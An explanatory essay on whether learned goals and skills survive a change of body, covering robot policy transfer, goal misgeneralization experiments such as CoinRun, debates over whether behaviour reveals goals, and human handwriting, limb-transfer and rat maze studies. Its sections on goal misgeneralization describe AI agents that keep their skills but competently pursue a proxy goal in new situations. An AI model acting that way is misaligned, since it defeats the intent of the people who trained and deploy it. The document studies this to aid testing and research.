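# Whether Learned Goals and Behaviours Survive a Change of Body

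## What can carry over to a new body, and how to tell

Animals and machines learn to act through a particular body, which researchers call the learner's *embodiment*. It consists of the learner's limbs or joints, its sensors and the actions available to it. A robot arm with seven joints and a wrist camera is one embodiment, a swimming rat is another, and a language model that can only write into a chat window is a third. An embodiment changes when engineers move control software from one robot to another, when an injury or a tool alters what an animal can do with its limbs, or when a company connects a chat model to a web browser or a robot arm.

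What carries over from earlier training is often unclear. It may be the *intended goal*, the outcome that the trainer or experimenter wanted the learner to pursue. It may be a *proxy*, a cue, place or outcome that accompanied the intended goal in training and that the learner can pursue instead. Or it may be only the movements. All three can produce the same behaviour as long as the body and surroundings stay the same.

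Roboticists care about transfer because gathering experience on physical robots takes a lot of time and equipment. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, gives the example of the robot model RT-1, whose makers needed 17 months and 13 robots to collect roughly 130,000 demonstrations. Anything a second robot can reuse saves some of that work. AI safety researchers have a different concern, that a system may keep its skills in new circumstances but use them in a way nobody intended.

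### Terms from robot learning

A *policy* is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write it as π(a | h, c), the probability of each action a given the history h of observations and earlier actions and a context c, such as an instruction. The agent's *action space* is the set of commands it can issue, such as joint angles, hand positions or mouse clicks. The choice of action space matters when a policy is moved to another body, because a policy that outputs seven joint angles has no command for an eighth joint.

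Most policies come from one of two kinds of training. In *imitation learning*, the trainer records demonstrations, often by steering the robot by hand or remote control, and adjusts the policy until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, a reward signal scores the results, and training increases the policy's expected total reward. Demonstrations record actions but not their purpose. A reward signal scores outcomes, but the policy can learn the wrong goal even when the signal is correct.

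*Distillation* means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more others, the teachers. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. Given camera images and an instruction, it outputs actions.

### Commands, paths and goals

Reaching for a cup admits of at least three descriptions, and any of them might be the part that survives a change of body.

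The lowest level consists of commands to joints or muscles, such as keeping the shoulder where it is and bending the elbow by 90 degrees. The next is a path of the *end effector*, the part that does the work at the end of a limb, such as a hand, a gripper or a pen tip. Roboticists say that such a path lies in *task space* because it describes where the end effector goes in the world, whichever joints or muscles move it. The highest is the goal, which here is for the hand to reach the cup, wherever the cup is. Psychologists use the term *motor equivalence* when someone reaches the same result with different muscles, joints or limbs. This implies that something above the level of commands has carried over.

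Imitation researchers call this difficulty the correspondence problem. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) takes it from Chrystopher Nehaniv's work. If the learner's limbs have different dimensions from the demonstrator's, they will trace different trajectories, which raises the question of which aspects of the behaviour have to match. In *Human to Robot Whole-Body Motion Transfer* (2019), the robot must find actions for its own body that lead from a corresponding starting posture, through corresponding subgoals, to corresponding poses. A robot could match the poses closely and miss the subgoals, or the reverse, so somebody has to decide which kind of correspondence counts. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) reviews earlier studies that used separate measures for how well the states matched and how well the actions matched.

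For robots, the stated aim is usually to carry over the highest level. Mehta and colleagues want the target robot to preserve the intended outcome in the environment and adapt the means to its own body. Whether a given policy does that has to be tested by experiment, and a small example shows what the experiment needs.

### A two-joint arm

Take an arm that moves in a flat plane, with its shoulder at (0, 0) and two links of lengths L₁ and L₂. Let θ₁ be the angle of the first link and θ₂ the bend at the elbow. The hand is then at

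x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Both links have length 1, and a cup stands at (1, 1) throughout training. The arm reaches it with joint angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so the first link lies along the x-axis and the second points straight up.

If the second link is replaced by one of length 0.5, the same angles bring the hand to (1, 0.5), half a unit below the cup. A policy that preserves the hand's position has to use different angles. The squared distance from the shoulder to the cup at (1, 1) is 2, so the law of cosines gives cos θ₂ = (2 − 1² − 0.5²) / (2 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.75. The elbow angle is therefore about 41.4 degrees and the shoulder angle about 31.5 degrees. Both angles have changed, but the hand still reaches the cup.

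This success is ambiguous because the policy may be going to the cup or to the point (1, 1), where the cup happens to stand. Moving the cup to (1.2, 0.5) distinguishes the two. A policy that copies the old hand position still goes to (1, 1) and misses the cup by about 0.54. Only a policy that tracks the cup reaches it, with angles of about 2.4 and 63.9 degrees.

| Test | Copies joint angles | Copies hand position | Tracks the cup |
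|---|---|---|---|
| Old arm, cup at (1, 1) | reaches it | reaches it | reaches it |
| Old arm, cup at (1.2, 0.5) | stops at (1, 1) | stops at (1, 1) | reaches it |
| Short arm, cup at (1, 1) | stops at (1, 0.5) | reaches it | reaches it |
| Short arm, cup at (1.2, 0.5) | stops at (1, 0.5) | stops at (1, 1) | reaches it |

Changing only the arm distinguishes copied joint angles from the other two possibilities, but it can't show whether the arm is reaching for the cup or for a place, because the cup is still where it was in training. Moving the cup separates those two. If the arm is unchanged, however, copied joint angles and a copied hand position bring the hand to the same point. All three columns therefore differ from one another only in the last row, where the arm and the cup's position have both changed.

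In a *separating test* like this, the intended goal, the proxy and the old movement each call for a different action, so the learner's choice shows which one it acquired. The test can only distinguish between candidates that the experimenter thought of. For example, if the cup was the only red thing on the table, a policy that goes to red things would pass in every case, and the experimenter would need to test it with a blue cup and a red box to find out.

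### Goal misgeneralization

An arm that moves smoothly to (1, 1) while the cup stands elsewhere has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation even though the training signal was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They define it as occurring when some aspect of the environment changes after training and the agent then earns little reward, because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. A new body counts as such a change, since it alters what the agent observes and what its actions do.

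The formal version of the definition compares two explanations of a trajectory: either an agent produced it while pursuing one of many possible goals, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal. A trajectory shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and it is more probable under the agent explanation. Langosco and colleagues calculated this on a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for trajectories that ran to the goal's old position, and 0.067 for trajectories that imitated a memorized route and took random steps everywhere off it. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

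Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game with computer-generated levels. The character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

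Both "go right" and "go to the end wall" could explain that result, so the team made the wall permeable to tell them apart. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that acts had therefore learned different proxies in the same training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin to explain goal misgeneralization, but describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. This is slightly inaccurate, because the coin was originally beside the wall and the agent ran past that spot too.

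In this game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and got the same failure. Scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make their agent collect coins anywhere. When they made the coin invisible to the original agent, its score hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident. This doesn't fully match the result of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would have.

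CoinRun is not direct evidence about a change of body. The character kept the same shape and controls throughout, and the only change was that the coin was no longer reliably at the right-hand end, as in the second row of the table.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation covers any learning system, whereas the earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues covers only reinforcement learning. The later definition is stricter in another respect, because it requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little tuning compared with learning from scratch, though they call this account of capability provisional. A case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the system has this capability and its behaviour fits some other goal but not the intended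 one.

This extra condition matters when the body changes. The short arm can reach only 1.5 units. Suppose the cup is at (1.3, 1.3), about 1.84 units away, which the old arm could reach. A short arm that stretches straight towards the cup earns no reward but looks goal-directed, so the formula of Langosco and colleagues, taken literally, would classify this as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' account it is a capability failure, which seems the better classification. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give an extreme case in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they replace a mouse in a maze with cheese by a stone. The stone cannot move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour.

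Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that was tested under both kinds of change. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. When they turned the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Flipping the image amounts to changing a sensor, which is a small change of embodiment. This change destroyed the skill, so the agent's behaviour no longer gave any evidence about its goal.

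### Whether behaviour can show a goal

All these experiments record what a system does. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that behaviour cannot establish which goal a system has learned, or whether it has learned one. The coin agent might just be following a bad rule of thumb. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stricter definition, under which a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They write that it is an open question how far networks without a separate model of their environment meet this definition.

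Changing a system's body can help test the objection. A rule of thumb such as "press the right-hand button when the way is clear" works only while the button does what it did before. A system that predicts outcomes could learn how the new body moves and then find another way to reach the same outcome. If a system kept pursuing one outcome in very different bodies, that would therefore be better evidence of a goal than CoinRun provides. It still wouldn't be proof, because a system with enough training might have a separate rule of thumb for each body.

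The usual reply is to define "goal" more loosely. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour can be viewed as solving some task well, without requiring an inner representation or a desire. Hadshar grants that this may be enough, because a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever goes on inside it. On this reading, a goal is a summary of choices across many tests, and it is useful if it predicts choices not yet observed.

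Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running each of the 276 pairings of 24 objects 100 times. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability that the agent picks A over B as σ(score A − score B), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Scores from three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairings, although nothing in the training had required the agents to be so consistent.

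The same data show how hard it is to predict which proxy an agent will follow. In these mazes, shape mostly influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Yet when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to go to a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose colour over shape and took the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that a preference from the first stage of training could persist through the second. However, all their agents had the same four moves and saw the same kind of image. An equivalent test for a change of body would involve fitting the scores in one body and using them to predict choices in another.

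Rajcic and Søgaard would not accept even the modest reading as a measurement. One can always specify a goal more finely. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or to keep for later. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a better or worse fit between a system and somebody's formal model of it. They may well be right, but separating tests still work, because such a test only compares two or three stated candidates, such as the cup and the point (1, 1). It does not have to show that "the cup" is the most precise description of what the policy pursues.

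*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions that are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. These assumptions include that the agent acts optimally and that it generalizes perfectly to new environments, and a new body puts the second in doubt.

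### What a success rate leaves out

Most robot experiments report how often the robot succeeded, which is simpler than running a separating test. To interpret that figure, readers need to know at least how much training the policy had on the new body (a *zero-shot* test allows none) and how well the robot would have done without any help from elsewhere. *Negative transfer* means doing worse with experience from elsewhere than with the same amount of the target's own data alone. He and Xu report a case from simulated manipulation tasks, in which researchers started a robot on one task with part of a network from another. On a pick-and-place task with obstacles, its average success was lower than after training from scratch. A 60% success rate on a new arm could therefore be better or worse than the robot would have achieved without the outside experience.

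The success rate also doesn't identify the source of a gain, as He and Xu point out. The gain may come from the other robot's data, a pretrained vision model, or the engineers' work. In navigation, for example, a policy may output waypoints, which a controller on board each wheeled robot, quadruped or drone turns into motor commands. The policy can then succeed on a new machine without any motor command having carried over, because it never issued one. Shortcuts can also raise the score as long as the test resembles the training. A policy takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature, such as camera angle, that predicted the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task.

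He and Xu therefore ask for comparisons that vary only what is transferred and keep the target data, the evaluation and, where applicable, the architecture the same. They graded 185 published claims by this standard. The comparison isolated what was transferred in 145 of them, including 27 of the 31 claims about a change of embodiment. Only one of those 31 also reported the number of trials or training runs together with a measure of spread. A single rater did the main grading, on a hand-picked set of papers, so the figures describe that set and not the whole field.

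Careful comparisons of this kind can show that data from one robot helped another, but not whether the second robot reused commands, a path or a goal. In the last row of the table, the short arm with the copied joint angles stops 0.2 units from the cup, and the one with the copied hand position stops 0.54 units away. If the experimenter counts anything within 0.25 units as a success, the first policy passes and the second fails, even though the first kept only its old joint angles and the second adjusted them to bring the shorter arm's hand to the old position.

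## Writing with the other hand, the foot or the mouth

Most people have trained only one hand to write, but they can try writing with the other hand, a foot or the mouth, so handwriting is a convenient test of what survives a change of limb. Psychologists often trace the idea of motor equivalence to Karl Lashley, who published samples of such writing in 1942. *Writing legibility of selected effectors* (Hughes, Beanland and colleagues, 2020) reports that Lashley's two writers wrote with each hand, both normally and in mirror image, and then with their teeth. Each writer's samples were easy to recognise as the work of one person.

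A person's arms are mirror images, so a left arm that repeated the joint movements of the right would write backwards. A right-hander who writes in the usual direction with the left hand must therefore be using different joint movements.

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how the nervous system chooses a movement, since the body has more joints and muscles than most tasks need. This is Bernstein's *degrees-of-freedom problem*. Knowing the goal is not enough to predict the movement, because even the two-joint arm of the previous section can reach the cup at (1, 1) in two ways, with angles of 0 and 90 degrees or of 90 and −90 degrees. A third joint would give it infinitely many ways.

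Two later demonstrations became the standard evidence for motor equivalence. P. A. Merton published the first in a 1972 *Scientific American* article, *How we control the contraction of our muscles*. According to Wright (1990) in *Generalized Motor Programs*, Merton compared a phrase written with the fingers and wrist to a version about ten times larger, written with the elbow and shoulder of the same arm. Raibert (1977) presented the second in *Motor Control and Learning by the State Space Model*. One person wrote "Able was I ere I saw Elba" with the usual hand, with the usual arm and a rigid wrist, with the other hand, with the pen between the teeth, and with the pen taped to a foot. Merton and Raibert both emphasised how similar the letters looked.

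Hughes and colleagues describe Raibert's five samples as alike in size, spacing and slant, but Betti, Deceuninck and colleagues (2019) note in *Action Observation and Effector Independency* that writing done with a foot is larger. Wright saw small differences of shape in both sets. With only one sample from each limb, nobody can tell whether such differences come from the limb or from ordinary variation. Finished samples also don't show how fast or how smoothly each limb wrote.

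### A stored path and a translator for each limb

Wright recounts that psychologists in the 1960s used *motor program* to mean a stored set of forces, speeds, durations and muscle sequences for one particular movement. They argued that the parts of a skilled movement often follow one another too quickly for the performer to check each result before starting the next part, so the performer must have stored the sequence in advance. Later theorists preferred a *generalized motor program*, which leaves some values unset until the moment of movement, so that a writer can write larger on a blackboard without learning every letter again. The boldest version also leaves the choice of limb unset.

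*A Model for Motor Control and Learning* (Raibert, 1977) divides the control of movement between two processes. A high-level process describes the desired path without regard to the mechanics of any limb. A low-level process, specific to one limb, computes the motor commands that move that limb along the path.

Gilet, Diard and Bessière (2011), in *Bayesian Action–Perception Computational Model*, built a computer model of reading and writing on similar lines. It stores a letter as a series of up to 16 points on the page, each with the pen's velocity there. The points lie at the start and end of the trace, at sharp corners, and wherever the pen is moving exactly horizontally or vertically. A printed v needs three points, such as (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 2), and multiplying every coordinate by ten gives a v large enough for a blackboard. A separate module turns the path into joint movements,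 so a different arm needs new joint angles, as the shorter arm did to reach the same cup, but the stored points stay the same.

A foot that has never written has still moved in many other ways. In Raibert's model, the system learns from data it gathers about a limb during practice, without needing to correct errors. Walking and kicking might therefore supply some of the data a foot needs to follow a written path. On this theory, a limb that has never written should produce roughly the right shapes, though perhaps clumsily.

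Wright finds a tension in the theory, because a motor program is supposed to hold the fine detail that people acquire through practice, but a program that works for any limb can contain nothing about particular muscles and joints. It is unclear where the detail is stored, or how it combines with the abstract part. Wright also would not say that pressing a button with a finger and pressing it with an elbow use the same generalized motor program if they share only an intention. The important question is how close the shared part is to the control of muscles.

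### Drawing a remembered shape

People might be able to do all this without any stored motor program. Someone who remembers what their handwriting looks like can make a stroke with the foot, look at the result and decide on the next stroke. Wright compares this to forgery. A forger can reproduce the outline of a signature without the signer's motor skill, and the forgery passes if people examine only the outline. The speed and rhythm of the strokes are much harder to fake.

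He therefore recorded the movement of the pen as well as its trace. Six right-handed students wrote their first names and a short equation on a digitizing tablet, 20 times in each condition. They wrote small with the right hand, large with the right arm, and small with the left hand. The pen left no ink. In half of the trials a screen showed the trace as the student wrote, and in the other half it appeared only afterwards.

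The overall shapes were similar in all conditions, but the left hand took about 1.7 times as long as the right and broke the writing into many more small strokes. Wright counted the extra points at which the pen slowed within a normal stroke and found 258% more of them for names and 231% more for the equation. One student's K lost most of its characteristic loop.

Slow, jerky writing fits the forgery explanation. But that explanation also predicts that hiding the trace would badly disrupt the left hand, and it did not. Wright concedes that the test was imperfect, because the students could always see their hand and the pen, and had to look up at the screen to see the trace. He still thinks it likely that the two hands used different strategies and shared only an abstract representation of the letters' shape.

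Large writing with the right arm is a better candidate for a shared program. If two movements speed up and slow down in the same pattern, apart from scale, the ratio of their lengths equals the ratio of their durations times the ratio of their peak speeds. For names, the large version took 1.26 times as long and had 1.75 times the peak speed, which gives 2.20, close to the measured length ratio of 2.24. For the equation, 1.24 times 1.92 gives 2.38, but the measured length ratio was 2.71. The students may have used one program to write their much-practised names with either the hand or the arm, and written the equation in some other way. This is tentative, because there were only six writers, and Wright wanted a direct test of the speed patterns.

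Zarandi, Stucchi and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the preferred hand on drawing movement*, found that timing was more stable across hands than shape. They had 40 people draw ellipses with each hand at three speeds. Neither duration nor peak speed depended on the hand, and people who were slow with one hand were also slow with the other (a correlation of 0.94 at normal speed). But the non-dominant hand drew rounder ellipses, and at normal speed the elongation of a person's ellipses was only weakly correlated between hands (0.38, not significant).

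This result fits poorly with a theory in which shape is what the limbs share. It may be less relevant to handwriting, because everybody copied the same ellipse and had little room for a personal style. With both hands, the pen slowed in tight curves according to the same mathematical law. Crawling fruit-fly larvae also follow that law, so it is weak evidence for a stored program.

### Legibility and personal style

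One member of Hughes's team had watched several hundred students try to write with a foot or the mouth, and none had come close to Raibert's samples. She or a colleague raised this with Richard Schmidt, whose textbook reprints the samples, and he answered that "if people can't write with their feet, the world should know about it". Hughes and colleagues repeated Raibert's task with 31 people aged 19 to 75.

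The participants wrote "Motor learning is fun" three times in each of five ways. The researchers scored the most legible attempt from 1 to 5, based on how many of its 18 letters were readable.

| Limb | Mean legibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Usual hand | 5.00 |
| Usual hand, wrist held still | 4.96 |
| Other hand | 4.77 |
| Mouth | 3.61 |
| Foot | 2.74 |

A score of 3 meant 9 to 12 readable letters, so the typical foot sample was hard to read. The scorers also knew the sentence, which probably made them generous. Most samples by mouth and foot were at least twice the size of the others. Age made no significant difference, which counts against the suggestion that older people would do better because they had written by hand for decades.

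Hughes and colleagues conclude that no generalized program for writing with different limbs exists, but their measurements don't establish this. An unpractised foot may write illegibly even when the program is sound, just as a plotter with loose bearings draws an illegible letter from perfect instructions. The team also reports that the best writers' letters kept a clearly similar style and shape in all five conditions, as Raibert had claimed. For most of the others, spacing and letter construction deteriorated along with legibility. The results do show that Raibert's writer was far from typical.

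Practice evidently matters. In *Factors Affecting the Clarity of Non-Dominant Handwriting versus Dominant Handwriting*, Trotman, Tyler and colleagues collected 1,440 samples from 180 people, who had no chance to practise. Of the 24 who normally wrote with the left hand, 14 could write clearly with the right hand on an upright surface with a marker. None of the right-handers could do the same with the left hand. Perhaps left-handers get more practice with their other hand because tools are often made for right-handers. Trotman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sandve and colleagues in which nine right-handers wrote 114 words a day with the left hand. After 15 days, or about 1,700 words, their writing was legible.

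The survival of style is more informative than the survival of legibility. If only the goal of writing readable words carried over, a person writing with a foot could use the plainest letters possible. A slanted t or a looped K is unnecessary for legibility and harder to draw with a clumsy limb. When such features reappear anyway, the writer has carried over both the goal and a particular path of the pen tip in task space. The path does not survive in every detail, since the student's K lost its loop.

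This argument has two difficulties. First, someone copying their own handwriting from a visual memory of it would also reproduce its style. Style is therefore evidence for a remembered path or shape, but not for one stored as a motor program. Second, Hughes and colleagues told people to write as normally as possible, which made the usual style part of the task. To separate the old path from the goal, a test could take people whose normal handwriting is hard to read and reward them only for legibility. If they still produced their own awkward letters with the foot when plainer ones would earn more, they would be following the old path at the expense of the goal.

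### Scans of people writing

Brain imaging is another way to look for something the limbs share. Rijntjes and colleagues (1999) asked people to sign their names with the dominant index finger and with the big toe on the same side. Betti and colleagues report that both tasks activated areas in front of the primary motor cortex that normally serve the dominant hand, including the dorsal and ventral premotor cortex. Rijntjes and colleagues inferred that these areas store the movement and that the foot can use them.

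Horovitz, Gallea and colleagues (2013), in *Functional Anatomy of Writing with the Dominant Hand*, scanned 13 right-handers who wrote a sentence in capitals, drew zigzags and tapped, each with the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. To isolate writing, they looked for areas more active in writing than in tapping, then excluded those that zigzagging also activated. The remaining areas were premotor and parietal areas on the left side of the brain and parts of the cerebellum. Several areas, including part of the left dorsal premotor cortex, were more active when people wrote with the right hand than in any other task. Writing with the practised hand thus seems to involve additional brain activity, which fits Wright's view that much of a skill belongs to the limb that acquired it.

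Neither experiment can establish what the shared areas store. Writing, unlike zigzagging, requires thinking of words and letters, so an area that is active for all three limbs might store spelling or a visual image of the letters instead of a path for the pen. The participants in the second experiment wrote without seeing the result, so continuous visual correction probably does not explain their performance, but Horovitz and colleagues did not measure how well they wrote. All these people had also learned to write by hand first, unlike people born without hands.

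### Reaching and grasping with a foot

Reaching and grasping, unlike writing, need no letters or spelling. In *Are reaching and grasping effector-independent?*, Liu, Caracoglia and colleagues (2022) had 14 people touch a block on a table with the right hand and with the right foot. Twelve of them also grasped blocks 5, 10 or 15 millimetres wide, using the thumb and index finger or the first two toes. Few people have experience of grasping with a foot. Cameras tracked a light on each digit used for grasping.

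| Measure | Hand | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching: time to peak speed | 0.310 s | 0.321 s |
| Reaching: total time | 1.05 s | 1.16 s |
| Grasping: time to peak speed | 0.316 s | 0.320 s |
| Grasping: total time | 1.09 s | 1.58 s |
| Extra opening per extra mm of block width | 0.81 mm | 0.30 mm |

The hand and the foot took almost equally long to reach peak speed, and the foot was slower only after that point. Many researchers think that people plan the first part of a reach in advance and steer the last part by what they see and feel. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the plan does not depend on the limb, but that the final correction may. They acknowledge that inexperience with the foot could also explain the slow finish.

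Like the fingers, the toes opened wider for wider blocks before touching them. But this adjustment came much later in the movement than with the fingers, and it could only be small because the toes opened almost as far as they could for every block.

The evidence for an identical first phase is weak. Liu and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between hand and foot with how well they fit no difference. By convention, a value below one third supports no difference, and they found 0.32 for reaching and 0.28 for grasping. The block also always stood in the same place, so people may have planned to reach the block itself or just its location, as with the cup at (1, 1).

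### Learning a force with one arm

Force-field experiments come closer to a separating test. The participant holds a robot's handle and reaches for targets while the robot pushes the hand sideways. After a few hundred reaches, the participant has learned to push back and moves almost straight again. The experimenter then tests the other arm.

Because the arms are mirror images, this test can distinguish two things the person might have learned. Suppose the robot pushes to the right, which swings the right forearm outwards but the left forearm inwards. A person who has learned to push left in the room will do well with the left arm if the robot still pushes right, whereas a person who has learned to pull the forearm inwards will do well only if the robot now pushes left. Researchers call the first description *extrinsic* and the second *intrinsic*, or joint-based.

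Criscimagna-Hemminger and colleagues (2003) found that learning to reach against a robot's force with one arm helped the other arm only when the force kept its direction in the room. Learning transferred from the right arm to the left, but not the reverse. Malfait and Ostry (2004) then reported that transfer occurred when the robot introduced the force abruptly, causing large errors in the first reaches, but not when the force increased gradually. One interpretation is that people notice a sudden push and think of a response they can use with either arm.

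Both experiments measured transfer by how far the hand strayed from its path. As Carroll, de Rugy and colleagues (2015) point out in *Enhanced crosslimb transfer of force-field learning*, a person can reduce these errors by stiffening the arm or correcting faster, without having learned the force. A better method is to have the robot hold the hand on a straight line and measure how hard the person pushes sideways in anticipation of the force. Joiner and colleagues (2013) did this and found about 12% transfer from the right arm to the left, whether the force was introduced abruptly or gradually.

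Carroll and colleagues used the same method with 48 right-handers in six groups. In their field, the force was at right angles to the movement and proportional to its speed:

F_x = −k v_y
F_y = k v_x

Here v_x and v_y are the hand's velocities along the two axes, and k was either 13 or −13 newton-seconds per metre, depending on the direction of the push. At the target speed of about 0.7 metres per second, the robot pushed with roughly 9 newtons. Half of the participants reached in a horizontal plane, where a sideways push has opposite effects on the joints of the two arms. The others reached in a vertical plane extending forwards from the chest, where a push up or down affects both arms alike, so the extrinsic and joint-based descriptions agree.

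Transfer was 26% of the original learning in the upright plane and 9% in the horizontal plane. If people had stored the force only by its direction in the room, the plane should have made no difference. Carroll and colleagues conclude that people store it in both forms, which conflict when the arms move horizontally. Learning transferred in both directions between the arms, and it also transferred after gradual training in the upright plane. After gradual training in the horizontal plane, transfer did not differ reliably from zero on the main measure, though it did when the researchers averaged the force over the whole movement.

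Even at best, only about a quarter of what one arm had learned transferred to the other. This fits Raibert's account fairly well, because he assigned forces to a process specific to each limb. But if the two arms' processes were wholly separate, nothing would transfer, so the arms must share some knowledge of forces.

People can also transfer a strategy from one limb to another. In *Learning to stand with sensorimotor delays generalizes across directions*, Rasman, Blouin and colleagues (2024) strapped participants upright into a robot that moved their bodies 0.3 seconds after they acted, which made balancing very hard. The participants learned to control their sway by pressing with an index finger, and afterwards they also balanced better with their legs. The muscles and forces were quite different, but participants in the training experiments said they had deliberately learned to make calmer,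 smaller movements, a strategy a person can use with any limb.

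## Rats in a maze: learning a place or learning a turn

A rat that runs a maze without errors may have learned a sequence of muscle movements, a series of turns, or where the food is. Psychologists argued over which for the first half of the twentieth century. Their experiments avoid one problem of the handwriting studies, because rats can't be instructed to keep to their usual style. Experimenters can also move the food, the starting point or the whole maze without altering the rat's body, or change how the rat moves in the same maze.

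### The maze habit as a chain of movements

John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought that a trained rat runs a maze by a chain of reactions. *Associative Basis of Landmark Learning and Integration in Vertebrates* (Leising and Blaisdell, 2009) describes the theory as follows. The start box triggers the first movement, the feeling of that movement in the rat's muscles and joints (*kinaesthesis*) triggers the next, and so on until the rat reaches the food. On Watson's theory, the rat does not need to know where the food is.

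Watson tested the idea in 1907 by depriving rats of other senses. Curtis (1936), in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*, recounts that blind rats, partly deaf rats and rats without a sense of smell could run the maze about as well as normal ones. One rat that had lost its sight, smell and whiskers also learned it, though with difficulty. Watson concluded that kinaesthesis was the main guide. Maier and Schneirla (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, object that no rat had lost all its outer senses at once, so the remaining ones might have helped.

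Carr and Watson found more direct evidence in 1908. They built a maze of long parallel alleys with a removable middle section, so they could shorten the alleys without changing the order of the turns. Rats that had learned the long version ran too far and hit the end walls of the short one. When the experimenters lengthened the alleys instead, the rats tended to turn where the junctions used to be. Leising and Blaisdell describe a version with a single straight alley, in which rats ran past food placed in front of the new end wall. They also cite Stoltz and Lott (1964), whose rats repeatedly ignored a large pile of food on a path they knew well, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

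Other results did not fit the theory. Watson placed trained rats at unfamiliar starting points inside the maze, and in 60% of cases they immediately set off the right way, although one straight alley feels like any other except in length. Turning the whole maze 180 degrees left every movement the same, but sighted rats had to relearn it. In 1915 Stella Vincent trained rats in a raised maze with hinged side walls and then let the walls down. The distances and turns stayed the same, but Curtis reports that the rats had to learn the maze as if it were new. A habit made only of movements should have survived these changes.

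### Swimming, wading and rolling through the same route

D. A. Macfarlane made the opposite change in *The Rôle of Kinaesthesis in Maze Learning* (1930), keeping the route and altering the movements. Rats first learned to swim through a flooded maze. Macfarlane then put in a floor just below the surface, so they had to wade. The change disturbed the rats briefly at the start of the maze, but they then followed the old route with hardly any errors.

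Swimming and wading use the muscles in different sequences and feel different. If the rats had relied on the feeling of each movement to trigger the next, the changed feeling of the first movement would have failed to trigger the second, and they would have had to relearn the maze.

Injuries can change a rat's movements even more drastically. Maier and Schneirla describe a 1926 experiment in which Lashley and McCarthy damaged the cerebellum of rats that already knew a maze. The rats lost their balance and coordination, and some "literally rolled their way through the maze". They still remembered the route perfectly, and even rats that the experimenters had also blinded entered no blind alleys. Lashley and Ball (1929) and Ingebritsen (1932) cut pathways in the spinal cord that carry sensations from the body to the brain, but the rats still kept the habit.

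All these experiments are evidence against the lowest of the three levels, the commands to particular muscles. They do not show that the rats knew where the food was. A rat can turn left at the first junction and right at the second whether it swims, wades or rolls. Something it sees, hears or feels at each junction might trigger the turn, which it might then make in whatever way its body allows.

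Finding out what the rats were using at the junctions was surprisingly hard. John Shepard, at the University of Michigan, built a maze of identical units in which the rat had to turn left at every junction except the last, where it had to turn right. Shepard expected that rats could identify the last junction only by kinaesthesis, from the rhythm of their movements, much as people recognise the last step of a familiar staircase in the dark. The rats learned the maze easily, even with 29 units. But they also found the last junction when Shepard started them from different units, which made any learned rhythm useless. Changing the sights and smells and swapping sections of wall had no effect.

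The rats finally made errors when Shepard changed the material under the linoleum floor. He suspected that their footsteps sounded different in different places. Curtis then rebuilt the maze on a layer of sand. According to Maier and Schneirla, ten rats that had mastered five units in an average of 5.3 trials now needed an average of 72 trials for three units, and two had still not learned after more than 100. In later experiments Curtis found that rats did best on smooth concrete and worst on a suspended wire screen, though they learned something on every floor. So for years rats had passed what looked like a test of kinaesthesis by using a cue nobody had thought of. Similarly, a policy that goes to red things would pass every test with a red cup.

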